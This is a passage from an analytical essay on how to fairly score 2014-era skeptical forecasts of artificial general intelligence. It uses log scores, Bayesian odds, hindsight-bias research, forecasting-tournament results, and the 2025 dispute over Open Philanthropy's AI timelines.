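| 10 years | 6.7% | 0.435 | 0.319 | 0.189 | −0.83 | −0.57 |

If AGI has not arrived, the 200-year forecaster has the best score, but not by much. We measure how strongly the evidence favours one forecaster over another by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened. The 200-year forecaster gave it 0.959 and the 26-year forecaster gave it 0.726, so the evidence favours the 200-year forecaster by about 1.3 to 1. Someone who found the two equally believable in 2014 should now put 57% on the 200-year forecaster and 43% on the other.

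If AGI has arrived, the 26-year forecaster gave that a probability of 0.274 and the 200-year forecaster gave it 0.041, so the evidence favours the 26-year forecaster by 6.7 to 1. The same person should then put 87% on the 26-year forecaster. The 200-year forecaster would gain an equally large lead only if AGI had still not arrived by about 2097.

So the absence of AGI in 2026 does little to support the skeptics, because people who expected it around 2040 also thought it probably wouldn't have arrived by now. The absence counts more heavily against the 10-year forecaster, but even there it favors the 200-year forecaster by only 2.2 to 1, which is weak evidence.

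A median of 200 years is also a much milder forecast than "not for 200 years", because it leaves a 50% chance that AGI will come sooner. Suppose a fourth forecaster was 95% sure that there would be no AGI before the end of 2214. With a constant yearly chance, that implies a probability of only 0.3% for AGI by 2026. If AGI has not arrived by then, the fourth forecaster leads the 26-year forecaster by 1.4 to 1, hardly better than before. If it has, the 26-year forecaster leads by 89 to 1. Being so confident gains almost nothing in the first twelve years and risks a great deal, so it matters that Brooks never said how sure he was.

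### Averaging over definitions

Whether AGI has "arrived" depends on the definition, so a judge might try to combine the two results. If the judge's credence that AGI has arrived is *c*, a forecaster who gave it probability *p* has an expected log score of

*c* ln *p* + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *p*)

By this measure, the 200-year forecaster scores better than the 26-year forecaster when *c* is below about 13% (about 16% with the Brier score). Above that, the 26-year forecaster scores better, until the 10-year forecaster becomes the best at about 41%. A judge who sees even a one-in-seven chance that Chen and colleagues are right about AI having reached human-level intelligence should therefore prefer the 26-year forecaster to the 200-year one.

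It is less clear what such an average measures. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) uses the same formula, the cross-entropy score, to score one person's forecast against another's when no outcome is available. Because the log score is proper, a forecast scores best under this formula when *p* equals *c*, so the judge rewards forecasters for having given a probability close to the judge's own present opinion.

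Averaging is reasonable if the judge is unsure about a fact. For example, we might agree to use the 2013 survey's definition but not know whether machines can do 45% or 55% of jobs. The credence then stands in for a result that somebody could in principle find out. Averaging also makes sense if the judge is unsure what a forecaster meant, as with Brooks in 2014.

When people differ only over what to call AGI, no discovery would settle which definition they should prefer. A judge who gives a text-only definition a 20% weight is expressing a preference, and can decide which forecast wins by choosing that weight.

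The average also assumes that each forecaster would have given the same probability under every definition. A sensible forecaster would give an easier standard a higher probability, because it can't be met later than a stricter one that includes it. Somebody who expected machines that could do most jobs in 200 years might have expected a good conversational program in 30. If we score that person at 0.041 under both definitions, we are scoring a forecast they never made. It is more honest to report the two results separately, each with its definition, than to publish one averaged score.

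### When the yearly chance is not constant

Few people believe that AGI was as likely to arrive in 2015 as it will be in 2045. Even when a survey asks for several dates, someone has to decide how to spread the probability between them. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a continuous curve to each respondent's answers is a matter of judgment.

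We can test how much this matters by keeping the medians and changing the shape of the curve. If the probability of no AGI after *t* years is 2^(−(*t*/*m*)^*k*), where *m* is the median, then *k* = 1 gives the constant yearly chance used above. With *k* = 2, the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily, and with *k* = ½ it starts high and falls. The next table compares the 200-year and 26-year forecasters.

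| Yearly chance | If no AGI, evidence for the 200-year forecaster | If AGI, evidence for the 26-year forecaster | Credence in "arrived" at which the 26-year forecaster overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 26% |
| Constant | 1.3 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 13% |
| Rising | 1.2 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 3.5% |

The absence of AGI is weak evidence in every row, but the evidential weight of its arrival ranges from 2.4 to 55. Any precise figure for how badly a skeptic has failed therefore depends mostly on a curve the skeptic never specified.

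A rising curve suits someone who thinks several hard problems must be solved one after another, which leaves almost no chance of finishing early. Allen and Greaves argued roughly this way, and so did Brooks when he listed what deep learning lacked. A falling curve suits someone who thinks the current methods may work quite soon, but that the wait could be very long if they don't. That is closer to what Brooks implied when he called the time scale "a completely open question". His critics can fairly use the rising curve to judge his reasons for expecting centuries, but not to judge that remark.

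### Milestones on the way

Scoring only "AGI or no AGI" ignores nearly everything that happened between 2014 and 2026. If two forecasters gave different probabilities to an intermediate milestone, such as passing a difficult exam or proving a famous theorem, the outcome can help show who forecast better.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 26-year forecaster had given a 10% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2026 without AGI having arrived, and the 200-year forecaster had given it 2%. If that happened, it would favour the 26-year forecaster by 5 to 1. The absence of AGI on its own favours the 200-year forecaster by 1.3 to 1, but the 5 to 1 figure already includes this, so a forecaster can be right that AGI has not arrived and still score worse.

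Real forecasters have missed milestones like this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI timelines, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had given this kind of result a 7% chance by December 2027. If the solution holds up, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −2.7.

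He had also forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

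Some of these results settled early, so Lehmann's warning applies. If AI passes an end-of-2026 forecast in July, we can mark the forecast as too low at once, but if AI is behind a forecast, we have to wait until the end of December to mark it as too high. The misses in mathematics are far too large for this delay to explain, but forecasters will still look more uniformly pessimistic in a tally made in October than in one made the following January.

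A more basic difficulty in using milestones against the skeptics of 2014 is that most of them gave no probabilities for those milestones. Critics can still ask whether a skeptic's reasons implied that an event was unlikely, as they can with Brooks's claim that deep learning hardly helped with understanding categories. But they can't assume that anyone with a long timeline must have ruled out a particular impressive result.

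Benchmark scores also have weaknesses as milestones. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on a popular knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training. They also point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. A forecaster who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still do badly on AGI, since a good record on precise, short-term questions doesn't necessarily carry over to vague, long-term ones.

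### When other forecasters change their minds

We could score old forecasts against newer ones instead of waiting for the outcome. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a long-range prediction platform, compares this to how futures traders settle gains and losses daily at the market price. The platform would score forecasts provisionally against milestones and "the consensus of future forecasters". By this method, the 200-year forecaster has been losing for years because most published timelines have shortened.

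Later forecasters know things that nobody knew in 2014, so a shift in their views is some evidence about when AGI will come. The evidence is stronger if they reached their new views separately than if they all changed their minds after reading the same report. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who forecast AI often share social networks and incentives, so they can all make the same error.

Opinion can also reverse quickly. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. A year later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

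The main cause was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from this estimate was under 4% even in its most aggressive model. That was a good reason to revise the model. But if we had scored skeptics against Kokotajlo's dates, their scores would have risen in 2025 and fallen again in 2026, even though nothing had changed about whether AGI had arrived.

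Some surveys deliberately use expert opinion to decide the outcome of a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about whether, before 2100, more than half of a panel of experts and forecasters will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The definition of AGI is fairly strict, covering nearly all non-physical professional work at a limited cost. Asking a panel whether it has been met avoids having to test every occupation.

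But forecasting what a panel will say is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. The panel could agree too early because of an impressive product launch, or too late because its members are stubborn. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after critics objected that it had blurred this difference when presenting answers to a similar question.

The same objection applies more strongly to judging skeptics by the current consensus. A futures contract eventually settles against a real price, so a trader who was right when everyone else was wrong gets paid in the end. Someone who correctly said in 2014 that AGI was 200 years away could be scored as wrong for the rest of their life, because the forecast would not resolve until the 2200s.

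## Hindsight bias and what could have been foreseen

A score shows how a forecast turned out, but critics of the skeptics usually also mean that Brooks or Allen should have known better on the evidence they had. That is hard to judge fairly in 2026, because every judge knows how good language models became. People who know an outcome tend to see it as more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

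### A war in Nepal and Nixon's trips

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought well in mountains that suited their raids, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students then estimated the probability of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

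One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read that a different one of the four possible outcomes had happened, so three of those groups read something false. Fischhoff repeated this with other events and other students, for 24 comparisons in total. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. English-speaking students gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% if they had read only the passage and 57.2% if they had also read that the British won.

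The students also differed on which facts mattered, depending on who they believed had won. Those who believed the British had won rated the line about caution 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their probabilities for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known what happened. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. This third task is the closest to that of a critic of Brooks, who has to reconstruct how things looked to somebody else.

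Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union that May, students in Israel gave probabilities to fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or a joint space programme with the Soviets. Between two weeks and several months later, they were asked to recall those probabilities and then say which of the events they thought had happened.

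About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, as Fischhoff and Beyth expected, and that result could easily be due to chance.

By the students' own account, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance took place. But when they recalled their forecasts, they remembered rating almost none of the events that happened as unlikely. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this hinders learning, because people who gave an event a 30% chance but remember giving it 50% will conclude that they more or less saw it coming and see little reason to forecast differently next time. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence has described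 something similar among intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events they are following.

### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Hindsight bias covers at least three errors: distorted memory, overestimating how inevitable an event was, and overestimating how foreseeable it was. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) distinguish these in *Hindsight Bias*.

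Somebody who says in 2026 "I always thought language models would get this far" may be misremembering, and their old emails could settle whether they are. Saying that language models were bound to work, given enough text and computing power, is a claim about inevitability. The charge that Brooks should have foreseen this in 2014 is about foreseeability, and it needs more support than the other two claims.

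An event can be inevitable without being foreseeable, so a critic who shows that a technology was bound to succeed hasn't yet shown that anybody could have known it would. Blank and a colleague found in 2006 that people could look back on the outcome of Leipzig's bid for the Olympics as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Perhaps language models were bound to succeed, given how much text the internet held and how fast computing was getting cheaper. But nobody in 2014 could have studied the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, because Google researchers only published it in 2017.

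Outcome bias is judging a past decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) lists it among the many other names for hindsight bias, but the distinction is useful. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that kills 2% of patients over a treatment that kills 10%, and the patient dies. A relative shows hindsight bias if they now think the surgeon should have seen that the risk was really 20%. They show outcome bias if they accept the 2% figure but still call the recommendation bad because the patient died.

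Outcome bias could one day help the skeptics. If AGI still doesn't exist in 2200, people may praise Brooks for his judgment, even if his reasons were poor. Sotala's objection to Brooks's confidence about an unknown time scale is equally good whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2227.

### How large the bias is

Hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a mean *d* of 0.39, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. A correlation of 0.17 converts to a *d* of about 0.35, so the two results are similar.

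If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people would make a different decision because of the bias. Their estimate was zero in some settings and at most 7% to 27% in others.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues (not the Chen and colleagues who say AGI is here) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication catalogue of the open-science group FORRT, gives a mean *d* of 0.60, larger than in either meta-analysis. But in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo repeated the same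 experiment with 431 Brazilians, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons afterwards, they got a *d* of 0.12.

FORRT counts a second failure, by Pinto in 2024. Its one-sentence result nearly matches the wording of the Brazilian paper, and both studies concerned symptoms of depression, so they may well be the same experiment. One success and one or two failures don't outweigh more than a hundred earlier studies. However, the average effects reported in those studies are probably too high, because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Hindsight bias is most likely real, but nobody should assume that it has a large effect on every judgment about the past.

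### When people disagree about the outcome

Hindsight bias can apply to AGI even though people disagree about whether it has arrived, because the bias depends on what a person believes happened. Most of Fischhoff's students were reacting to outcomes that had never happened, and they still showed the bias. In the Nixon study, students often disagreed with one another and with the newspapers about the results of the trips, so Fischhoff and Beyth sorted each answer by what that student believed had happened.

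People who agree with the *Nature* commentary that AGI has arrived will therefore tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee in 2014, while those who agree with Marcus that it has not will tend to overestimate how obviously sensible the long timelines of 2014 were. The Nixon study weakly suggests that the second error is smaller. Students distorted their memories less for events that had not happened, but that difference came mostly from one class.

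Everyone does agree that language models became very capable, so Fischhoff's finding about relevance applies here. In his 2014 essay, Brooks discussed deep learning, IBM's Watson, the hand-written facts of Cyc and the simulation of a worm's brain. A reader in 2026 immediately picks out deep learning as the one that mattered, but a reader in 2014 had to guess which of four research programmes with impressive supporters would matter.

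These experiments are a limited guide to how people now judge Brooks. The students read one paragraph about a war they had never heard of and had no stake in the answer, while many of the people now judging Brooks have followed AI for years. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task changes the size of the bias.

Some of the change in people's views is also proper learning. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back. If two of the first four are red and two are blue, the chance of blue on the fifth draw looks like 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, we should conclude that there are probably more blue balls than we thought, so the chance was above 50% all along. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment in which people who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their earlier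 estimates, but also got better at estimating new ones. A critic may likewise have learned that simple methods can achieve a lot with enough computing power. That knowledge is useful for the next forecast, but it would be unfair to blame Brooks for not having it beforehand.

The typical size of the bias also matters. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds readers gave it. Suppose a critic thinks that a sensible person in 2014 would have given a 20% chance to chatbots as good as today's by 2026. Halving those odds, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 8, gives about 11%. This isn't a real correction, since the doubling comes from students reading about Gurkhas. But a bias of this size would weaken the critic's complaint against someone who had said 5%, while hardly helping someone who had said 0.1%.

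Fischhoff pointed out that nobody can check the probability of a one-off event. If somebody says there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s, nobody can prove them wrong. The best substitute is what well-informed people wrote before they knew the outcome.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the risks of human catastrophe and made forecasts on many smaller questions that would have answers within a few years. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the success of chatbots can't have influenced the results.

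The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to settle. Four were about AI progress, and three of those were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

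| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the olympiad question alone, the evidence favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would give about 65 to 1, but that would exaggerate the experts' lead, because the same rapid improvement in language models settled all four.

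The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

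If skilled forecasters with money and reputation at stake gave 2.3% to an event less than three years away, it would be unreasonable to blame anyone in 2014 for failing to predict it. But the tournament doesn't prove that the event was unforeseeable, because there is some evidence that the forecasters made an avoidable mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two earlier contests organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. Professional forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in the first contest, in 2021, and did so again in the follow-up, even though they could have known about the first miss. Experts did even worse than the forecasters in those contests but better in the tournament, so expertise in AI doesn't reliably help.

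The tournament is also a weaker defense of the skeptics than it first appears. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast about mathematics was too low, but it left the event possible. A skeptic who spoke as though nothing important could happen for centuries implied an even lower probability without stating one.

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute has so far found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about any of the long-run risks. Superforecasters and AI experts had disagreed widely about AI. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

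This counts against a popular argument among critics that people who were right about AI progress have earned trust about AI catastrophe. It counts equally against dismissing a skeptic's view of AGI because they misjudged a benchmark. The evidence for both points is thin, since only 38 questions have settled and most had nothing to do with AI. A more relevant question, which settles in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

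### The people who did see it coming

Critics can reply that some people expected roughly what happened, which proves it was foreseeable. *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument in its title. Legg is the best single example, because his forecast that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s was in print by May 2015, so nobody can suspect him of misremembering it.

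A larger and more recent group has a good short-term record. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but 20 points too low on hacking tasks and 7 points too high on programming. Half of them expected HLMI, in the strict sense of the 2023 survey, by 2030.

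This shows that by early 2025 an attentive person could predict benchmark progress about a year ahead. It is very weak evidence about what was foreseeable in 2014, when these benchmarks did not exist and there was no trend in them to follow. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Even this unusually bullish group underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the real figure was $30.4 billion.

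The reply also has a selection problem. If a hundred people each pick a different year of the century for some event, one of them will be right whichever year it happens, and will be able to give reasons. To learn whether the event was foreseeable, we need to know how many people reasoned the same way and were wrong. The philosopher William MacAskill recalls that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers argued for five-year timelines because they thought scaling up existing methods would go a long way. He now calls them "broadly qualitatively correct" but too aggressive about the numbers. They understood the mechanism better than almost anyone, but AGI had not arrived by the end of 2022.

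But Legg and these researchers do show that anybody who asked around could have heard the case for fast progress. A skeptic who was unconvinced in 2014 but gave fast progress a modest probability, say 10%, would have little to apologise for now.

### The argument over Open Philanthropy's timelines

In December 2025 the same kind of accusation came up among people who took AI risk seriously. Open Philanthropy was a large foundation tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* estimates that the foundation held most of the money in AI safety. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her report compared the computing power needed to train such a system with quantities from biology, such as the computing done by a human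 brain, and projected when somebody could afford that much. Its median date was about 2050.

The accusation came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Some of his own early dates for advanced AI had already passed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly those at Oxford, had held "bad AI timelines" and had put the risk of ruin much too low. He believed that these views had decided who got funding, and asked for evidence to the contrary from before ChatGPT. He did not think it was a defence that the foundation had conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared this to a man in an expensive suit telling the passengers on a sinking ship that his analysis does suggest a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

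Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, responded with forecasts recorded in 2017. He had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group, to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each year, without seeing one another's curves. The median dates for the eight participants, who included Ord but not Bostrom, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

This is much better evidence than anyone's recollection, and it refutes the claim that Oxford as a whole expected a wait of 30 years or more, since six of the eight medians fell within 18 years. In the same discussion, MacAskill remembered Ord's 2017 median as 15 years away, but Ord had recorded 17. MacAskill may have been rounding or thinking of another conversation, but the error is in the direction Fischhoff and Beyth would predict for someone who now expects AGI soon.

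Ord added that the medians "have held up well", which is harder to accept. Only one of the eight dates has passed, and AGI by most definitions has not arrived. If we assume a constant yearly chance, Ord's 17-year median in 2017 gave AGI about a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and a colleague's median of 2079 gave it about 10%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the colleague over Ord, but only by 1.3 to 1. The medians have held up in the sense that they resemble what many forecasters believe today. Ord still has the full curves, and publishing them would let others score each one without guessing its shape.

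The commenter titotal objected to using the word "bad" at all, because neither AGI nor ruin has happened yet. This is right about accuracy, and it applies equally to Ord's "held up well". But people can reason badly about an event that hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so that part of his case can't be hindsight. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he summed up his old reply to Cotra: "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that, if pressed for a direction, he would say her timelines were too long.

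People still disagree about whether the method was as bad as he says. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* holds that his objection stands and that Cotra got the hardest number, the computing power needed for AGI, seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model and reached much shorter timelines by using his own estimate of that number. If so, the fault lay more in one input than in the whole approach. Still, a model that gives 2050 or 2027 depending on one guess can't justify much confidence in either date.

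AI forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's report forecast transformative AI, not AGI. The report defined transformative AI as software able to make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year. Barnett thinks a median of about 2050 is still reasonable for that, and his own is about 2045. Yudkowsky had described the report as giving a date for AGI, which changed the event being forecast. People make the same kind of change when they turn Brooks's remark about malevolent AI into one about AGI.

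Barnett's point is a better defense of the forecast than of Open Philanthropy. A funder of safety research needs to know when AI could become dangerous, which could happen long before the economy grows by 20% a year. If Open Philanthropy used 2050 as its date for danger, the funding could have come too late even if the forecast turns out to be perfect. Finding out whether it did would take evidence about its grants and meetings, which Ord's curves and Barnett's definition don't provide. MacAskill's impression was that people around the foundation mostly expected AI sooner than the report forecast, but he called this subjective. Yudkowsky had also said in advance that private dissent would not count unless it affected funding or publicity.

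Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant from the Oxford side, noticed how much moral judgment Yudkowsky had put into what he called a fact-check. Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as honest attempts to work things out in public, useful even where they were wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that the foundation's staff had been earnest but thought they had come to believe what suited their funders and friends. Supporting that accusation would take evidence about how they formed their beliefs. Cotra's forecasting ability doesn't seem to be the problem, at least over short periods, since she came third of 421 people in the 2025 survey.

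### Dated records and blind graders

Blank and colleagues report that warning people about hindsight bias has had limited success, and that asking them to imagine how things could have gone differently sometimes works better, though usually only with a lot of effort. Before grading Brooks, a judge could spend half an hour writing a plausible history in which deep learning stalled in 2017, and then ask whether his essay would look wise in that world. If it would, much of the reason it looks foolish now is that we know what happened.

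A written forecast with a date, a probability and a definition is easier to judge later, because nobody has to reconstruct it. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that in 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Those forecasts can be publicly shown to be wrong, unlike a funder's general outlook.

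It is too late to get such records from the skeptics of 2014, but a judge can still limit the evidence to documents from the time, such as the 2013 survey. The median answer among the most cited AI researchers in that survey was a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2024. We can compare a skeptic's confidence with that figure without knowing anything about ChatGPT. Someone who left almost no chance of AGI in the 2020s was more skeptical than the typical leading researcher even then.

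Graders should also judge remarks without knowing who made them. Someone could remove the names, mix the skeptics' statements with those of AI-risk proponents, and give every grader the same written definition and the same instructions about missing dates. Graders who disagreed would then have to argue from the wording. This would reduce favouritism but not hindsight bias, because the graders would still know what happened after 2014. It also works badly for famous remarks, since people who follow AI will recognise the one about overpopulation on Mars as Andrew Ng's.

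## How critics chose their quotations

Hiding a speaker's name from the graders doesn't remove the bias if someone picked the remark because it was the worst one available. A defender of the skeptics may suspect that critics quoted the most confident people in the field and left out their caveats. Four well-known works by AI-risk proponents offer a way to check this, though they are not a random sample of critics' writing.

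### The skeptics in four works

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near before starting work on safety. He names no AI skeptics, but he lists three reasons that heads of AI laboratories supposedly give in popular articles for thinking AGI is decades away: they don't know how to build it with present tools, their work is very hard, and they see every day how stupid their systems are. He doesn't say who wrote these articles, so readers can't check whether he summarised them fairly.

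The only AI skeptics Yudkowsky quotes are two anonymous members of a conference panel. Most of the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, so he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one panelist named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where the best programs then scored 50% or 60%. When a breakthrough a few months later fell short of 80%, Yudkowsky fairly credited the second panelist with leaving enough room for error.

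Yudkowsky does give names when he discusses other technologies. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky attributes a second remark to Fermi but admits that he didn't keep the citation.

The typical skeptic in Yudkowsky's essay thinks that AGI is far away and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. In the comments on LessWrong's copy, one reader held only the first of these views. She expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, but replied that useful safety work was probably already under way.

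In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark (2017) did name skeptics. Tegmark is an MIT physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety. His "techno-skeptics" believe that superhuman AGI won't arrive for hundreds of years, and he wrote that people should take them seriously because they include leading experts. His two examples, Ng and Brooks, were about the most confident he could have found. Moderates, who spoke of decades or admitted wide uncertainty, don't clearly fit any of his categories. He quotes Ng's Mars comparison without the "I don't know" from the 2015 interview, although he had also heard the argument from Ng in person.

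Tegmark took much more care with Brooks. They met at a birthday party in December 2014, a month after the Robohub essay, and Brooks said he was 100% sure that AGI wouldn't happen in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed him afterwards to ask whether he meant 99%, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%. Just isn't going to happen."

Brooks's essay gave no probability, but this email does, and it brings the deadline forward from 2214 to the end of Tegmark's life (he was born in 1967). Critics who describe Brooks as certain are therefore not exaggerating, since he could have softened the claim in private and refused to. Which event he meant is still somewhat unclear, because "it" in Tegmark's account could mean human-level AGI, superhuman AGI or the singularity. Brooks may also have been partly joking, since his essay had left the time scale open.

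In the version of the Rutherford story that Slate Star Codex reproduces, Stuart Russell didn't name the people he was criticizing. He told the story again in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he also answered Ng by name. He wrote that a better comparison than Ng's would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This reply doesn't depend on when Ng expected AGI, so it hardly matters whether Russell quoted him in full.

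The most recent example is *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It again uses flight to illustrate skepticism, but gives Wilbur Wright's prediction as a thousand years instead of fifty, without a source. It then cites a *New York Times* article, published about two months before the Wrights flew in 1903, that supposedly "confidently asserted" that flight would take a million years.

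A note quotes the passage, which is a joke about evolution. If a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly easily, the *Times* wrote, then "it might be assumed" that mathematicians and mechanics could evolve a flying machine "in from one million to ten million years". The writer clearly thought inventors were wasting their time, so the passage is still an example of a foolish dismissal, though not much of a forecast.

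The supplement also has some better evidence, from forecasters who weren't selected for being wrong. The Metaculus community's date for the first "truly general AI" fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. However, someone still chose which years to include, and the site's median for its easier AGI question later rose by two years.

None of the four works supports the accusation that critics routinely trimmed skeptics' quotations to make them look foolish. The complaint about which skeptics they chose is stronger, because Tegmark picked two people from the far end of the range of opinion and Yudkowsky mostly argued with people whom readers can't identify.

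### What failed denials can't tell us

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes the boldest use of stories like Rutherford's. It argues that nobody can be confident that superhuman AI won't arrive this century, "given the dismal track record of such techno-skeptic predictions", and gives two examples: Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

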